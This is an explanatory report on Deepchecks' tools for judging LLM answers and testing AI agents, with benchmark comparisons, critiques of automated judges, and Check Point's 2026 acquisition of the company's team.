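Gerner and colleagues tested the product's overall verdicts on five datasets of 100 answers each. Half the answers in each dataset were good, so random guessing would score about 0.50. The team made the bad answers for the three public datasets by inserting contradictions or invented facts or by swapping in similar but irrelevant text. Two customers supplied and labelled the other two datasets, which came from real applications. The paper compares Deepchecks with two other evaluation tools, RAGAS and LangSmith, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

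| Dataset | Deepchecks | RAGAS | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-dataset-12000 (public) | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| SQuAD (public) | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| HAGRID (public) | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Technical support (customer) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Job histories (customer) | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Gerner and colleagues acknowledge that the customer datasets are the better guide to real use. On technical support questions, three in ten of Deepchecks' verdicts were wrong, and with only 100 answers the true accuracy could easily be nine points higher or lower. The judge in the example above would score 0.85 on a balanced dataset, higher than Deepchecks scored for either customer. Errors in real applications are apparently much harder to detect than artificial ones.

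The comparison with the other tools is less reliable. Neither RAGAS nor LangSmith gives an overall verdict, so Gerner and colleagues combined each tool's scores using the rule they say gave it the best possible result. But RAGAS scored 0.46 on the job histories, where calling every answer good would have scored 0.50, so the rule was not the best possible for that dataset, though it may have been the best single rule for all five. As in the AugBoost paper, the weak baseline makes the size of the improvement hard to judge.

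An outside test suggests that RAGAS can detect real errors but misses many. In *ReDeEP* (2024), RAGAS found 63% of the hallucinations (claims that the source does not support) in answers by an older model, Llama 2 7B, to questions from the RAGTruth dataset. Judging from the other published score, about 70% of its flags were correct.

Gerner and colleagues also tested the grounding score on its own. They measured the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen grounded answer above an ungrounded one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Deepchecks scored 0.84 to 0.92 on three datasets. It beat RAGAS by 0.86 to 0.65 on a collection of human-labelled datasets, but only by 0.84 to 0.80 on biomedical questions.

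Recent research is more encouraging about LLM judges that have a correct answer to compare with. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) uses an LLM to check whether other models' findings match known facts. The paper re-ran the check five times on about 10% of the data, compared it with human judgements, and concluded that it was stable and reliable. Most remaining disagreements arose because the LLM was too strict, for instance by insisting on exact figures. However, the paper stresses that its LLM always has known facts to check against, which Tannor considers typically missing in LLM-based applications.

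### Know Your Agent

An AI agent is an LLM-based system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. At least two articles on testing agents carry Tannor's byline. According to Plushcap's summary, one shows developers how to record each step of a multi-agent system, score the steps and compare versions. The other introduces Know Your Agent, the company's testing service for agents.

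According to *Know Your Agent*, Deepchecks' documentation for the service, the developer first connects an agent and describes what it does. An AI system then writes up to 50 test scenarios, which vary in, for example, complexity, ambiguity and the need to recover from errors. Deepchecks runs them, records every step, and scores the steps from 1 to 5 on properties such as whether the agent followed its plan, called tools unnecessarily or gathered enough evidence. A separate score covers the whole conversation, because every step can look fine even when the user doesn't get what they asked for. Finally, the service groups the failures by type and suggests fixes.

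Deepchecks' unsigned post *Your AI Agent Is Failing* applies this to a system of agents that finds academic papers and suggests new research. The system scored 16% overall across 44 conversations. The web search tool scored 99%, but the agent using it scored only 24%. In some cases the agent stopped after one broad search. In others, the coordinating agent passed on a paper's title but left out the user's interest, such as medical imaging. This detail is useful to a developer, who might otherwise have blamed the search tool.

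But the post includes no human check of these scores, so the 16% is only as reliable as the automatic judges that produced it. Errors also add up when judges score many steps, and one of the conversations had 30. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of good steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 96% of flawless 30-step conversations.

The post includes a similar calculation for agents, in which 20 steps that are each 95% reliable give a success rate of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This assumes that steps fail independently and that any failure ruins the result. Real agents can sometimes notice a failed step and try again, so the figure illustrates the risk of errors over many steps but doesn't reliably predict how often agents succeed.

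Another vendor, Snowflake, has compared its agent judges with human annotations. It reports that they detected 95% of errors and located 86%, while simpler LLM judges located 49%. These are the seller's own figures and omit false alarms, but they show that a company can check agent judges against human labels.

The generated scenarios also have limits. AI-written test data can miss the quirks of legal filings or medical records, and can be unrealistic in less common languages, according to hamel.dev's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025). Deepchecks says in *How does KYA generate test scenarios for AI agents?* that different agents need different tests and that good teams keep adding real incidents to theirs. Adding incidents would help, but only after the agent has made the mistakes.

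### The sale to Check Point

On 19 May 2026, Check Point (2026) announced a definitive agreement to acquire Deepchecks' team and intellectual property. It wanted them for a platform it launched that day, in which AI agents manage the security of company networks. The agents can turn a plain-language request into firewall rules, remove unnecessary access permissions and diagnose faults. Security staff set the goals and approve high-impact changes.

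A mistake by such an agent could, for example, cut off a hospital's systems or leave a route open to attackers. Ofir Korzenyak, Check Point's vice president of AI technologies, said that any multi-agent system needs an evaluation layer to continuously measure and improve it, and that the Deepchecks team specialised in this. Security Boulevard's *Check Point Acquires Deepchecks as It Builds Out Agentic Security Platform* also presented the purchase as a way to check agents before and after release. The announcement did not mention what would happen to Deepchecks' customers or its open-source library.

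The companies did not disclose the price. CTech's *Check Point acquires Israeli AI startup Deepchecks’ team and technology* (2026) cites industry sources who estimated it at $10 million to $20 million, and a PitchBook figure of $14 million for the money Deepchecks had raised. It is unclear whether the PitchBook figure includes the $4.3 million that Grove Ventures reported in 2021; if not, the total was $18.3 million. With either total, the low estimate would mean a loss on the money invested and the high estimate a modest gain. Nobody has published how the parties would divide the price.

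For Check Point, this was a small deal and its fourth purchase of an Israeli startup in 2026. CTech put the combined price of the other three at about $150 million. Check Point was trying to move faster in AI while its growth was weak. Its first-quarter revenue had risen only 5% from the year before, and its shares had fallen more than 30% in six months.

### Tannor's present role

The sale's completion has not been publicly confirmed. Naschitz Brandes Amir (2026), the law firm that advised Check Point, refers to the "acquisition" in an undated notice but gives no closing date. In August 2026 the Deepchecks website carried a notice that the company "is joining forces with Check Point", which could describe a sale before or after completion.

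Tannor's role is unconfirmed as of early December 2026, though Tannor may have moved to Check Point. CTech named Tannor as chief executive of Deepchecks when it reported the sale agreement, and the company's profile still gave that title in August, beside the notice about Check Point. Companies often leave old staff pages online, so the profile is weak evidence that Tannor still held the post. Check Point's announcement described the team it was acquiring as LLM experts and Talpiot graduates, which fits both founders, but it named neither.
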